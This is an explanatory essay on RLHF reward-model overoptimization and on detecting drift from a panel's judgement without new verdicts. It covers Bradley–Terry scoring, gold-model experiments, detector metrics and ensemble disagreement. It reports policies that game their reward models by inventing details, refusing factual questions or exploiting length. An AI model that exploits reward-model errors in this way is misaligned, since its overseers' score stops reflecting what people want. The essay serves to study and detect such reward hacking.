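# Detecting when a reward model has drifted from a costly human judgement, without asking for that judgement again

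## How a cheap score comes apart from the judgement it stands for

A reward model is a learned model that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output. Developers use it in place of a judgement that is too expensive to collect every time they need one, such as a doctor's assessment of medical advice or a large group's verdict after discussion. They then train the AI system, known as the policy, to produce outputs that score well. This practice, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is a standard stage in training large language models. Its weakness is that the score can diverge from the judgement. As the policy's outputs change during training, their scores keep rising, but at some stage the people whose verdicts the reward model was meant to predict would stop agreeing with it. Asking those people again would show whether this had happened, but developers built the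 reward model to avoid asking them, so they are interested in signs of drift that need no new verdicts.

For example, a panel of several hundred people might deliberate on a public question and then compare pairs of draft answers to it, giving a few thousand verdicts over some weeks. A developer trains a reward model on these verdicts and uses it to score millions of answers that the panel never sees. The panel's considered verdict is the costly judgement. The divergence is the gap between the reward model's score for the policy's current outputs and the verdict the panel would give on them.

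In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,500 people to rate and compare machine-written summaries of public opinion, each person working alone. They trained a small model on 3,600 of the responses. It scores a summary in about 0.03 seconds, and its scores correlate with human ratings at about 0.48, against roughly 0.20 for the best general-purpose language model they tried as a judge. The small model is a useful substitute for human ratings, but it matches them only loosely, even before anyone optimizes against it. Having people deliberate together takes far longer. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a public consultation that rewrote the American rules for allocating donor kidneys. Patients and doctors praised the outcome, but the process took 20 years.

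### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one, so the training data usually consist of pairs with a winner marked. The reward model itself is typically a pretrained language model whose last layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. To connect that number to the verdicts they use the Bradley–Terry formula, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the model gives answers A and B the scores s(A) and s(B), then

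P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that the panel prefers A. A difference of 3 gives 0.95, and equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. If the panel preferred A, the penalty on this pair is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If it preferred B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and the next adjustment lowers A's score relative to B's.

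The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would fit the same verdict as well as scores of 2 and 1, so the scale has no natural zero, and a rise in the average score from 2 to 4 doesn't correspond to any fixed change in the panel's judgement.

### Optimizing against the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the policy for the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's parameters. The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that drafts statements of common ground for a group, works almost this way. According to Tessler and colleagues, a language model proposes perhaps 32 candidate statements, a reward model predicts how each participant would rank them, and a voting rule picks a winner from the predicted rankings.

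In reinforcement learning, the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats hundreds or thousands of times. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, which is the policy before this training began.

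The usual measure of that movement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the current policy and its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the current policy's outputs. It is zero when the policies are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If the reference policy opened half of its answers with a bulleted list and the current one opens 90% of them that way, this change alone contributes 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats.

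For the reward model, an output is out-of-distribution if it is unlike the reward model's training data. In the panel's case, that data is a few thousand pairs of answers, all written by an early version of the policy. As the policy is trained further, it writes kinds of answers that rarely appear in those pairs, so the reward model's scores for them are extrapolated.

### Why selection favours the errors

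Every reward model overrates some outputs and underrates others, so selecting the highest-scoring outputs favours both good outputs and overrated ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the score equals true quality plus independent random error. If quality and error are both normally distributed and have equal variance, an output that scores 3 points above average is on average only 1.5 points better. Quality still improves as the score rises, but more slowly, so this kind of error cannot explain a decline in quality.

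For quality to decline as the score rises, the relation between them has to change along the way. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model can learn to score longer answers higher without limit. This rule works until the policy writes answers longer than any the labellers compared. After that, the answers get worse as their scores rise. Gao and colleagues report that very long answers were a problem in other experiments they ran.

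Whether true reward rises before it falls also depends on how common the overrated outputs are at the start. A small numerical example in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) starts from an average true reward of about 0.31. When the score overrates bad outputs that are rare at first, selection raises true reward to about 0.68 before it concentrates on one of those outputs and drives true reward towards 0.10. When the largest error is on an output that is already common, true reward falls from the start. The rare case is more misleading because early checks would show real improvement.

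High accuracy on old data doesn't rule out errors that become common when a reward model is used to select answers. Suppose one answer in a thousand contains a phrase that the reward model scores above everything else and that the human panel would dislike. A test on 1,000 held-out pairs contains about two such answers, and misjudging both lowers accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which nobody would notice. With best-of-16, the phrase appears among the candidates for 1.6% of prompts. With best-of-1,000, it appears for 63%. Whenever it appears, the reward model selects an answer containing it. Reinforcement learning can raise the rate further by making the phrase itself more common.

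In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built one reward model on a Qwen language model and another on a Llama model, matched so that each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. Policies optimized against the Llama-based reward model largely stopped answering plain factual questions, leaving 67% and 98% of them unanswered, depending on the policy, up from 10% and 21%. Policies optimized against the Qwen-based one kept answering, and when asked about studies, towns or companies that do not exist, they invented details 97% to 100% of the time, a much smaller increase from 83% and 95%. The reward models' equal accuracy on the held-out pairs did not predict which fault would appear. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) makes the general point that agreement on a fixed set of comparisons does not measure the effect of a reward model's mistakes once the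 outputs being compared keep changing.

### Two demonstrations

Games showed the problem early and clearly because they have a built-in score to check a learned reward against. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on nine Atari games with the on-screen score blacked out. Each agent's reward came from a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry formula on comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program with access to the true score made the comparisons instead of a person, and the full schedule used 6,800 labels.

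Normally the labels kept arriving during training, so the reward model could adapt to the agent's new behaviour. The team also took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch against it. This didn't help significantly in any game, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye the new agent did much worse than agents in the ordinary runs. The reward model's estimate of the new agent's performance climbed while the agent's game score collapsed. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), who reprinted one of the plots from this experiment in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, attribute the failure to the missing feedback, because without new labels nobody corrects the loopholes that the agent finds.

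The published curves cover a single run per game, so they show that the collapse happens but give little idea of how often. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting failures of this kind only when they froze the feedback. While labels were still coming in, they saw temporary dips at most. A developer who cannot reconvene the panel is also working with frozen feedback.

Language has no built-in score, and tracing the gap between a reward model and human judgement would take a great many human labels. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, used a model in place of the humans. This substitute, called the gold model, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model from an earlier project. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The team set aside a tenth of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.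 They then optimized a policy against each smaller model, once by best-of-n and once by reinforcement learning, and tracked both the smaller model's score, which drove the optimization, and the gold model's, which had no influence on it.

With both methods of optimization, the gold score rose to a peak and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. For best-of-n, the KL distance depends only on n. It equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 10 nats for n = 60,000. The team chose a formula for the gold curve after seeing values of n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Larger reward models, and those with more training data, did better. A larger policy did not overoptimize more; its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size ranked answers barely better than chance, which is directly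 relevant to the panel with its few thousand verdicts.

Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the reward model's score keeps rising while the human judgement stalls or falls. In the chapter *Over Optimization* of his RLHF textbook, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones of the same kind. In overoptimization, the reward model may still do well on new examples of the kind it was trained on, but it misjudges the outputs that the language model has since learned to produce.

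A gold model is a convenient substitute for a human panel, but it leaves out the panellists' fatigue and inconsistency. Gao and colleagues say that their setup does not capture any gap between the labels people give and what those people want, and that reward models may resemble one another in ways that make the results transfer badly to humans. The location of the peak in their plots should therefore not be relied on to predict where a real panel's scores would peak. The rise and fall itself is harder to dismiss, because the Atari agents had already shown a similar divergence between a cheap score and a true one.

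Both experiments are now old, but the gold-model setup was still in use in 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used it with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) switched to a stronger gold model for its larger policies, on the grounds that the gold model has to be more capable than the reward model it checks.

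The same pattern appears when the cheap score comes from a language model prompted to grade answers against written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on medical questions with a cheap grader and had a stronger one, at 20 times the price, mark test answers every 20 steps. The stronger grader's marks peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap grader's marks kept rising to 72%. They argue that if the stronger grader were merely too strict, all its marks would be lower by a constant, so strictness could not explain the decline. They concede that the decline could come from a grader whose errors change along with the policy.

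The gold score does not always fall. In the reinforcement learning runs of Wang and colleagues, it levelled off and stayed roughly flat, which they attribute to the penalty on KL distance. Even so, 41% to 66% of the gain in the reward model's score was not matched by a gain in the gold score. A developer who waited for visible damage would have missed this.

In both the Atari runs and the gold-model experiments, the score used for training looked healthy throughout. The problem was visible in a second curve, which came from the game score in the first case and the gold model in the second. A developer who relies on a panel has neither. They have the reward model, the panel's old verdicts and a growing number of new outputs, and they can also train several reward models on the same verdicts and see where they disagree. The practical question is which of these could reveal the drift while the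 score is still rising.

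## Deciding what counts as divergence and how to score a detector

A developer can measure divergence, the gap between score and verdict, in several ways, and a reward model can do well on one measure while failing another. The developer has to choose a measure before choosing a warning sign, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a detector, meaning any rule that turns easily obtained signals into an alarm, has worked.

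### Four measures of the gap

Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that the reward model puts in the same order as the panel would. It needs only comparisons, but the result depends on whose answers make up the pairs. Two other measures concern the answer that the reward model selects from a set of candidates. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, define them formally. If R is the score and q the true quality on the same scale, then

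overstatement = R(selected) − q(selected)

loss against the best available = q(best) − q(selected)

The turning point of a training run is the step at which the average true quality of the policy's outputs peaks before declining.

Suppose the panel rates answers from 0 to 100, and the developer has rescaled the reward model's scores to match. Four answers to a question about rent control come out like this:

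| Answer | Panel's rating | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 |
| B | 40 | 40 |
| C | 35 | 35 |
| D | 20 | 55 |

The reward model selects D, the worst of the four answers to the rent-control question. The overstatement is 35 points and the loss is 30. The correlation between score and rating on this question is −0.53. A second prompt asks a simple question about how to register to vote. The panel rates its four answers at 95, 90, 85 and 80, and the reward model gives exactly those scores. Over all eight answers, the correlation is 0.90 and the reward model orders 9 of the 12 within-prompt pairs correctly, so both figures look respectable despite the failure on rent control.

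Overstatement and loss can each occur without the other. If the reward model scored every rent-control answer 35 points lower, it would still select D and the loss would still be 30, but the overstatement would be zero. If it ranked the answers perfectly but scored them all 20 points too high, the overstatement would be 20 and the loss zero. Afrin and Shihab point out that an error common to all answers to a prompt changes the overstatement but cancels out of the loss. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer who wants to measure overstatement has to tie them to an absolute scale first. A panel that only compared pairs has given no absolute ratings to tie them to.

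A reward model's overstatement of quality can grow while quality is still improving, as it does in Gao and colleagues' simplest case, where the errors are independent and random. Growing overstatement therefore doesn't mean that a run has passed its turning point either.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) counts a case as reward hacking only when optimization raises the score and lowers the true preference. By that definition, there is no hacking in the runs of Wang and colleagues, where the gold score levelled off while the reward model's score kept climbing. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) use a ratio that would reflect such a shortfall. They train one policy against the reward model and another, with the same settings, against the gold model, then divide the first policy's gain in gold score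 by the second's. If the gold score starts at 30 and reaches 45 in the first case and 60 in the second, the ratio is 0.5. A negative ratio means that training against the reward model made the policy worse. Computing the ratio requires a gold model, so it is a measure for experiments.

For best-of-n, the natural choice is the loss against the best available answer, since that is what a user misses out on. For reinforcement learning, a developer deciding when to stop training needs the turning point, and one deciding whether the reward model is worth using needs something like the ratio.

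### Why good agreement on old data can mislead

The two-prompt example exaggerates an effect that *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous models. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference labels that came with the data. The correlation was 0.47 over all answers, but fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. It found the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for random choice.

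The explanation is that most of the variance lay between prompts: about 81% of the variance in the reference labels and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores. Some prompts get weak answers from every model. The judge and the labels agree about those prompts, but that agreement doesn't help in choosing among the answers to any one of them. The overall correlation also depends on which answers are in the test set. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling the close candidates apart.

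Part of the poor result comes from ties. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores and tied on two-thirds of the pairs. When it compared two answers directly instead of scoring each alone, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%, though direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter test with four answers. A trained reward model gives finely graded scores and seldom ties, so it should avoid this part of the problem but not the rest. Bradley–Terry training on pairs never compares answers to different prompts, so a correlation across prompts measures something that the training did not optimize.

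Landesberg trained no policies, and the reference labels only approximate quality. Most of the candidates came from different models or from models given different instructions, whereas best-of-n draws them all from one policy. A pilot with answers from a single policy gave an overall correlation of 0.70 and captured 2.2% of the possible improvement. The pilot is the test closest to ordinary use, but it covered only 24 prompts, too few to trust the result.

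Measuring accuracy within prompts removes this problem, but the score still depends on which model wrote the answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixes of answer pairs from the policy and from other models. A stronger reward model supplied the true preferences. The reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked 76% of pairs from other models correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63% and 66% correctly, respectively. Anyone choosing between the two on a benchmark of other models' answers would have picked the wrong one. Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were strong on other models' answers but weak on the policy's own improved the policy less and tended to cause reward hacking.

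Razin and colleagues also show that accuracy alone does not make a reward model a good training signal. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, not on how far apart they are. If a reward model ranks every answer correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the answers that the policy is likely to write, the training algorithm gets very little signal. The relevant quantity is reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a set amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. In their experiment, a perfectly accurate reward model with a variance of 0.11 improved the policy much more slowly than inaccurate ones with variances of 0.31 to 0.63. After one pass through the data, the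 gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. They acknowledge that the second correlation is negative partly because they included a perfectly accurate reward model designed to make the policy improve slowly.

A detector should distinguish slow progress from divergence. A policy's quality may barely change even when the reward model ranks its answers perfectly. That reward model would be ideal for best-of-n, because selection there uses only the ranking.

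Wen and colleagues found mixed support for the advice to test on the policy's own answers. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped and used each in turn as the gold model for the others. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard collection of test pairs, had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the quality of the outcome under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. When they replaced the benchmark's answers with answers from the model they were going to optimize, the correlations became 0.64 and 0.65. This conflicts less with Razin and colleagues than it appears to, because both teams sampled from the policy before training. Neither measured accuracy on what the policy writes later, when divergence appears.

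Scores on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a newer fixed benchmark, correlated at 0.87 with best-of-n results across 113 reward models. When 17 of these models were used in reinforcement learning, the scores identified the weakest but did little to distinguish the rest. Some top scorers did badly because their developers had built them from a different base model than the policy's. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

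### What a detector may use

A detector has to work without new panel verdicts. The developer can train several reward models on the old verdicts, hold some verdicts back for testing, or check which kinds of answers the verdicts cover. The developer can also use the reference policy and any other model that might grade or compare outputs.

The developer can also look inside the models. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* trains a second model, the auditor, to recognize exploits from the reward model's internal representations. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports that the policy's internal states differed clearly between eight overoptimized answers and eight normal ones. These results suggest that a signal exists, but sixteen answers are far too few to tell how often it would be wrong.

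Sending suspicious answers to the panel breaks the condition, and so does asking the panel during a run whether the last alarm was right in order to adjust the alarm's threshold. In an experiment, a detector that takes the gold model's score as an input also breaks it, because the gold model stands in for the panel. Reusing old verdicts is allowed, but a developer who tries fifty detectors on the same 500 held-back verdicts and keeps the best has fitted the choice to those verdicts, and would need fresh ones to learn how good that detector is.

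### Testing a detector against the truth

Afrin and Shihab prove that comparing the scores within an ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share, so a detector needs at least one test against an outside measure of quality. Panel verdicts are scarce, so researchers have used several substitutes.

Gold models are popular because they can score every output at every step, which makes the turning point visible. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the reward model to imitate how real human preferences are too complex for the reward model to capture. The result can depend heavily on the choice of gold model. Wen and colleagues saw almost no decline in true quality during optimization with one gold model and a clear decline with another, although the reward models had similar accuracy in both cases.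 A detector tested against a single gold model may therefore pass because of which model was chosen. A gold model trained on individuals' ratings predicts what people like on their own, which may not be what a panel would conclude after discussion.

Tasks with checkable answers need no simulation. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew 32 answers to each prompt from the same model and checked them with programs, such as unit tests for code. On one set of programming problems, many reward models selected worse answers as the number of candidates grew, which showed real overoptimization without a gold model. But no unit test can settle how a panel would weigh tenants' interests against landlords', and Frick and colleagues note that correctness and human preference do not always agree. Game scores, as in the Atari experiments, are just as exact and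 are available automatically at every step, but they are even less like a judgement about text.

A language model is the most tempting substitute for human judgement because it can label any text, including answers to contested public questions, but it may make the same mistakes as the reward model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models acting as judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Adding judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), unanimous verdicts from nine judges were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected with independent errors.

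Such labels bias the test towards detectors that miss errors shared by the reward model and the labelling model, which are the errors a developer should worry about. If an overrated answer fools both models, the test records it as good, so a detector that misses it is scored as correct and one that flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) recommends using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that judges share.

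Expert labels do not have this fault, and experts will notice factual errors that a lay panel would miss. But this is also a drawback here. If the panel would have liked an answer that experts mark down, the test would count a high score from the reward model as a divergence, even though that score predicts the panel correctly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) raises a related problem with human labels in general. When human approval is used both to train a reward model and to evaluate it, the failures of training and evaluation are correlated. A second panel like the first would approve the same persuasive but wrong answers, so it could confirm that the reward model still matches the panel, but not that the panel is right.

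Frick and colleagues came closest to measuring a large group's verdict. They tuned copies of one 8-billion-parameter model with nine different reward models, put the results on Chatbot Arena and collected 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. Four of the nine tuned models ranked slightly below the untuned one, though within the margin of error. A reward model's accuracy on earlier human votes best predicted how its tuned model ranked, and accuracy in its weakest prompt categories was a better predictor than average accuracy. The experiment tested only finished models, so it doesn't show how they changed during training. Each voter also judged alone, and the cost ruled out testing more reward models.

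Given these limits, it makes sense to develop and compare detectors on gold models and checkable tasks, where many runs are feasible, and then to collect one batch of panel verdicts on outputs from a real run.

### Scoring the alarms

Suppose the batch contains 200 answers, and the panel finds that the reward model seriously overrated 40 of them. The detector had flagged 50 answers, including 30 of the 40. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 30/50, or 60%. Its recall, the share of seriously overrated answers that it flags, is 30/40, or 75%. The batch has to include unflagged answers as well. If the developer had sent the panel only the flagged ones, the precision would have been the same, but nobody would have known about the ten overrated answers that the detector missed.

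Precision and recall change with the alarm's threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random bad case above a random good one, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect ranking. If a detector scores two bad cases 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad case ranks higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors, but when bad cases are rare, most of the alarms from a detector with a high AUROC can still be false.

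An average AUROC can also hide a failure on one kind of case. *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for reward-hacking detectors, draws its cases from several sources. One fine-tuning method raised a detector's average AUROC but lowered its AUROC on some sources, most of all on a collection called School of Reward Hacks. A developer cannot know which source the next policy's faults will resemble, so the lowest AUROC on any source deserves as much attention as the average.

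When a detector is used to decide whether to stop a training run, its warning time also matters. This is the number of training steps from the alarm to the turning point. In the medical run of Yang and colleagues, the stronger grader's marks peaked around step 240, so an alarm at step 200 would have given 40 steps of warning. That figure is uncertain by about 20 steps, because the grader marked answers only that often. An alarm at step 20 would have given 220 steps of warning, but stopping then would have lost most of the improvement, so warning time means little without the quality the policy had reached at the alarm. A run that levels off without declining has no turning point, so the developer has to use the size of the shortfall instead.

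According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), comparing the first and last versions of the policy can show that it has learned a shortcut, but tends to date the onset to when the shortcut became obvious rather than when it emerged. A convincing date requires a baseline in which the shortcut is weak or absent, a period when it rises sharply, and later outputs in which it still earns reward. The evidence is four case studies, and in one of them the detector raised a confident alarm with the wrong date.

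The onset also varies from run to run. *SimHack* (2026) uses 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems, with reward hacking recorded at every step. The policy's initial tendency to hack did not alone determine when hacking began, which also depended on the training settings and on chance. A detector that gave 40 steps of warning in one run might give none in the next. Each run provides only one observation of warning time, however many outputs it produces, so a developer needs repeated runs with different random seeds. This is feasible with a gold model or a test suite, but not with a panel.

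## Building an ensemble and reading its disagreement

Most attempts to estimate how reliable a reward model is on a particular output begin by training an ensemble of reward models on the same verdicts and comparing their scores. If the verdicts establish which of two kinds of answer is better, every model that fits them should reach about the same result. If they don't, several models can fit the verdicts equally well and still score a new answer differently because they started from different random numbers. Disagreement within the ensemble should therefore rise when the policy begins to write answers that the old verdicts don't cover. Measuring this disagreement takes computing time but no new verdicts.

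### The procedure

1. Train K reward models on the old verdicts, changing something between them, such as the random seed.
2. Put their scores on a common scale, using answers that the reference policy wrote to prompts held back from training.
3. Score the policy's current answers to the same prompts with every model.
4. For each answer, compute the standard deviation of the K scores.
5. Compare these standard deviations with those for the reference policy's answers.

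The second step is easy to overlook. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so each model can have its own offset for every prompt, and unless these offsets are corrected, the standard deviation mostly measures them. The simplest correction is to subtract each model's average score over the reference policy's answers to a prompt from its scores for the other answers to that prompt. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate reward uncertainty, instead centres the scores during training, with a penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair. This pulls their midpoint towards zero.

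Rescaling every model's scores to the same spread is more debatable. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 1-point difference means a 73% predicted chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred, whichever model produced the scores. A model with widely spread scores is therefore making more confident predictions, and rescaling would hide that. Without rescaling, though, one overconfident model can dominate the ensemble's standard deviation.

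Comparing pairs also avoids the offsets. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had each member predict the probability that one summary was better than another and took the variance of those probabilities. A developer watching for drift could pair each current answer with a reference answer to the same prompt. But probabilities bunch together near 1. If one member scores the current answer 4 points above the reference and another scores it 8 points above, the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.9997, and the disagreement almost vanishes. Heavily optimized answers tend to have leads this large.

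The reference answers in the fifth step have to be ones the reward models were not trained on. Models trained on the same verdicts disagree less about the answers those verdicts cover than about new answers. A disagreement baseline taken from the training pairs would therefore be too low, and the current answers would look suspicious even if the policy had not changed.

### Five models and three answers

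Suppose a later version of the policy writes three new answers, E, F and G, to the rent-control question, and five reward models score them. The table gives the raw scores, with the centred scores in brackets.

| Model | Average for reference answers | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 (0.9) | 5.5 (3.5) | 5.0 (3.0) |
| 2 | −1.0 | 0.1 (1.1) | −0.5 (0.5) | 1.8 (2.8) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 (1.0) | 3.0 (2.5) | 3.6 (3.1) |
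| 4 | 4.0 | 5.2 (1.2) | 3.5 (−0.5) | 6.9 (2.9) |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 (0.8) | 5.0 (4.0) | 4.2 (3.2) |
| Mean | 1.3 | 2.3 (1.0) | 3.3 (2.0) | 4.3 (3.0) |
| Standard deviation | | 1.90 (0.16) | 2.36 (1.94) | 1.87 (0.16) |

Before centring, the three standard deviations are similar. After centring, the models agree closely on E and G but differ widely on F. If a typical reference answer has a standard deviation of 0.3, F's is more than six times as high. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) uses a cruder measure, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, which is 4.5 for F and 0.4 for both E and G.

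The average standard deviation of the three answers is 0.75, or 2.5 times the baseline, although two of the three are below the baseline. A developer should therefore look at the distribution as well as the average. They could find the standard deviation that only 5% of reference answers exceed, then track the share of current answers above it. If that share grows to 20%, a substantial minority of the policy's answers have become unfamiliar, even if the average has barely changed.

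High disagreement on F means that the verdicts do not determine its score, so the panel might still rate it very highly. G has the highest average score and almost no disagreement, so it is either a very good answer or one that all five models overrate for the same reason. The table does not show which.

### What should differ between the members

The easiest way to make ensemble members differ is to change the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the training data. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues varied only the seed and gave every member all the data, because members trained on less data had done worse. Gleave and Irving also varied the data. For each member, they randomly gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each member trained on about half of the comparisons. This tended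 to make disagreement a better guide to error, but the improvement was within the margin of error.

If a panel has given 3,000 verdicts, training each ensemble member on half of them leaves it with about 1,500. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed roughly 2,000 to rank answers noticeably better than chance. Members trained on so little data would disagree a great deal, mostly because none of them had learned much, so when verdicts are few it seems better to train every member on all of them and vary the seed.

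Ensemble members that differ only in seed or data still share a pretrained language model, along with whatever it learned to associate with good writing. Gleave and Irving suspect that this explains their poor results. They also see a trade-off in keeping each reward model close to its pretrained starting point, which lets it learn from a few thousand comparisons but leaves the members little room to differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models separately. That is too expensive for most developers if the only purpose is to detect drift, but they can fine-tune existing models from different families instead.

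The members can also share part of their weights.

| Form | What each member has of its own | Cost of K members |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | All the weights | K times the storage, K passes to score an answer |
| Adapters | Small added matrices in the model's layers | One shared model and K small files, still K passes |
| Heads | The final scoring layer or layers | One pass through the shared model, K small final steps |
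| Dropout | A random selection of the final features, with the rest switched off | One trained model, K small final steps |

The usual adapter method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves a weight matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, or 1.6% of the about 4.2 million in the full matrix.

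Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, show that adding heads to a reward model takes little extra compute or storage. They trained one reward model from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma language model, which took 51 hours on four graphics processors. They then froze everything except the final layer, added nine more copies of that layer and trained all ten for another 7 hours. The ten heads have 20,480 parameters in total, and the whole ensemble takes up 9.34 gigabytes, compared with about 90 for ten full copies of the model.

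The heads disagreed substantially. On each of four sets of benchmark answers, the median variance of the ten scores was above 3, or a standard deviation of at least 1.7 points. A difference that large turns an even choice into an 85% preference. The gap between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied from head to head, so constant offsets alone cannot explain the disagreement.

The ten models that Banerjee and colleagues describe as independently trained share every layer except their heads. Each head is a single linear layer trained on fixed inputs, so its objective is convex, and heads trained to completion on the same data would end up nearly identical. These heads went through only half a pass over the data. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the models' disagreement to limited data and random variation in training, but some of it is probably left over from the heads' random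 starting weights and would have disappeared with more training.

Random differences between the heads can help a detector if training removes them where the verdicts give strong evidence and leaves them elsewhere. *RewardUQ* does this with a penalty that holds each head near its own random starting point. Strong evidence outweighs the penalty, so the heads converge. Where the evidence is weaker, the heads stay closer to their starting weights and continue to differ.

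Another method in the same comparison, the Bayesian linear head, calculates the uncertainty directly with a single head. The model represents an answer by a list of features z, and H is a matrix that records how much the two answers in each training pair differed in those features, plus a small constant λ on its diagonal. The uncertainty is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

Suppose there are two features, factual detail and flattery, and the answers in each of 999 training pairs differed by 1 in factual detail and not at all in flattery. With λ = 1, the diagonal entries of H are 1,000 and 1. An answer with one unit of factual detail has an uncertainty of 0.03, and one with a unit of flattery has an uncertainty of 1, because the verdicts contain plenty of evidence about factual detail and none about flattery. The calculation cannot detect a fault that the features do not represent.

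### How many members

Coste and colleagues compared ensembles of different sizes by the quality of the policies they produced. Going from three to four members made a noticeable difference, but ensembles of four and five usually produced about equally good policies. In Gleave and Irving's experiments, disagreement tracked error somewhat better as they added members.

Four or five members may be enough to improve training, but their disagreement on any single answer is only a rough estimate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation calculated from K of them has a relative error of about 1/√(2(K − 1)), which is 35% with five members, 24% with ten and 16% with twenty. Averaging over a thousand answers removes much but not all of this noise, because the same few models score every answer. If five members happened to start out unusually alike, their disagreement would be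 too low on all thousand. Comparing it with their disagreement on the reference policy's answers corrects for part of this, since the same models score both sets.

### Using disagreement during training

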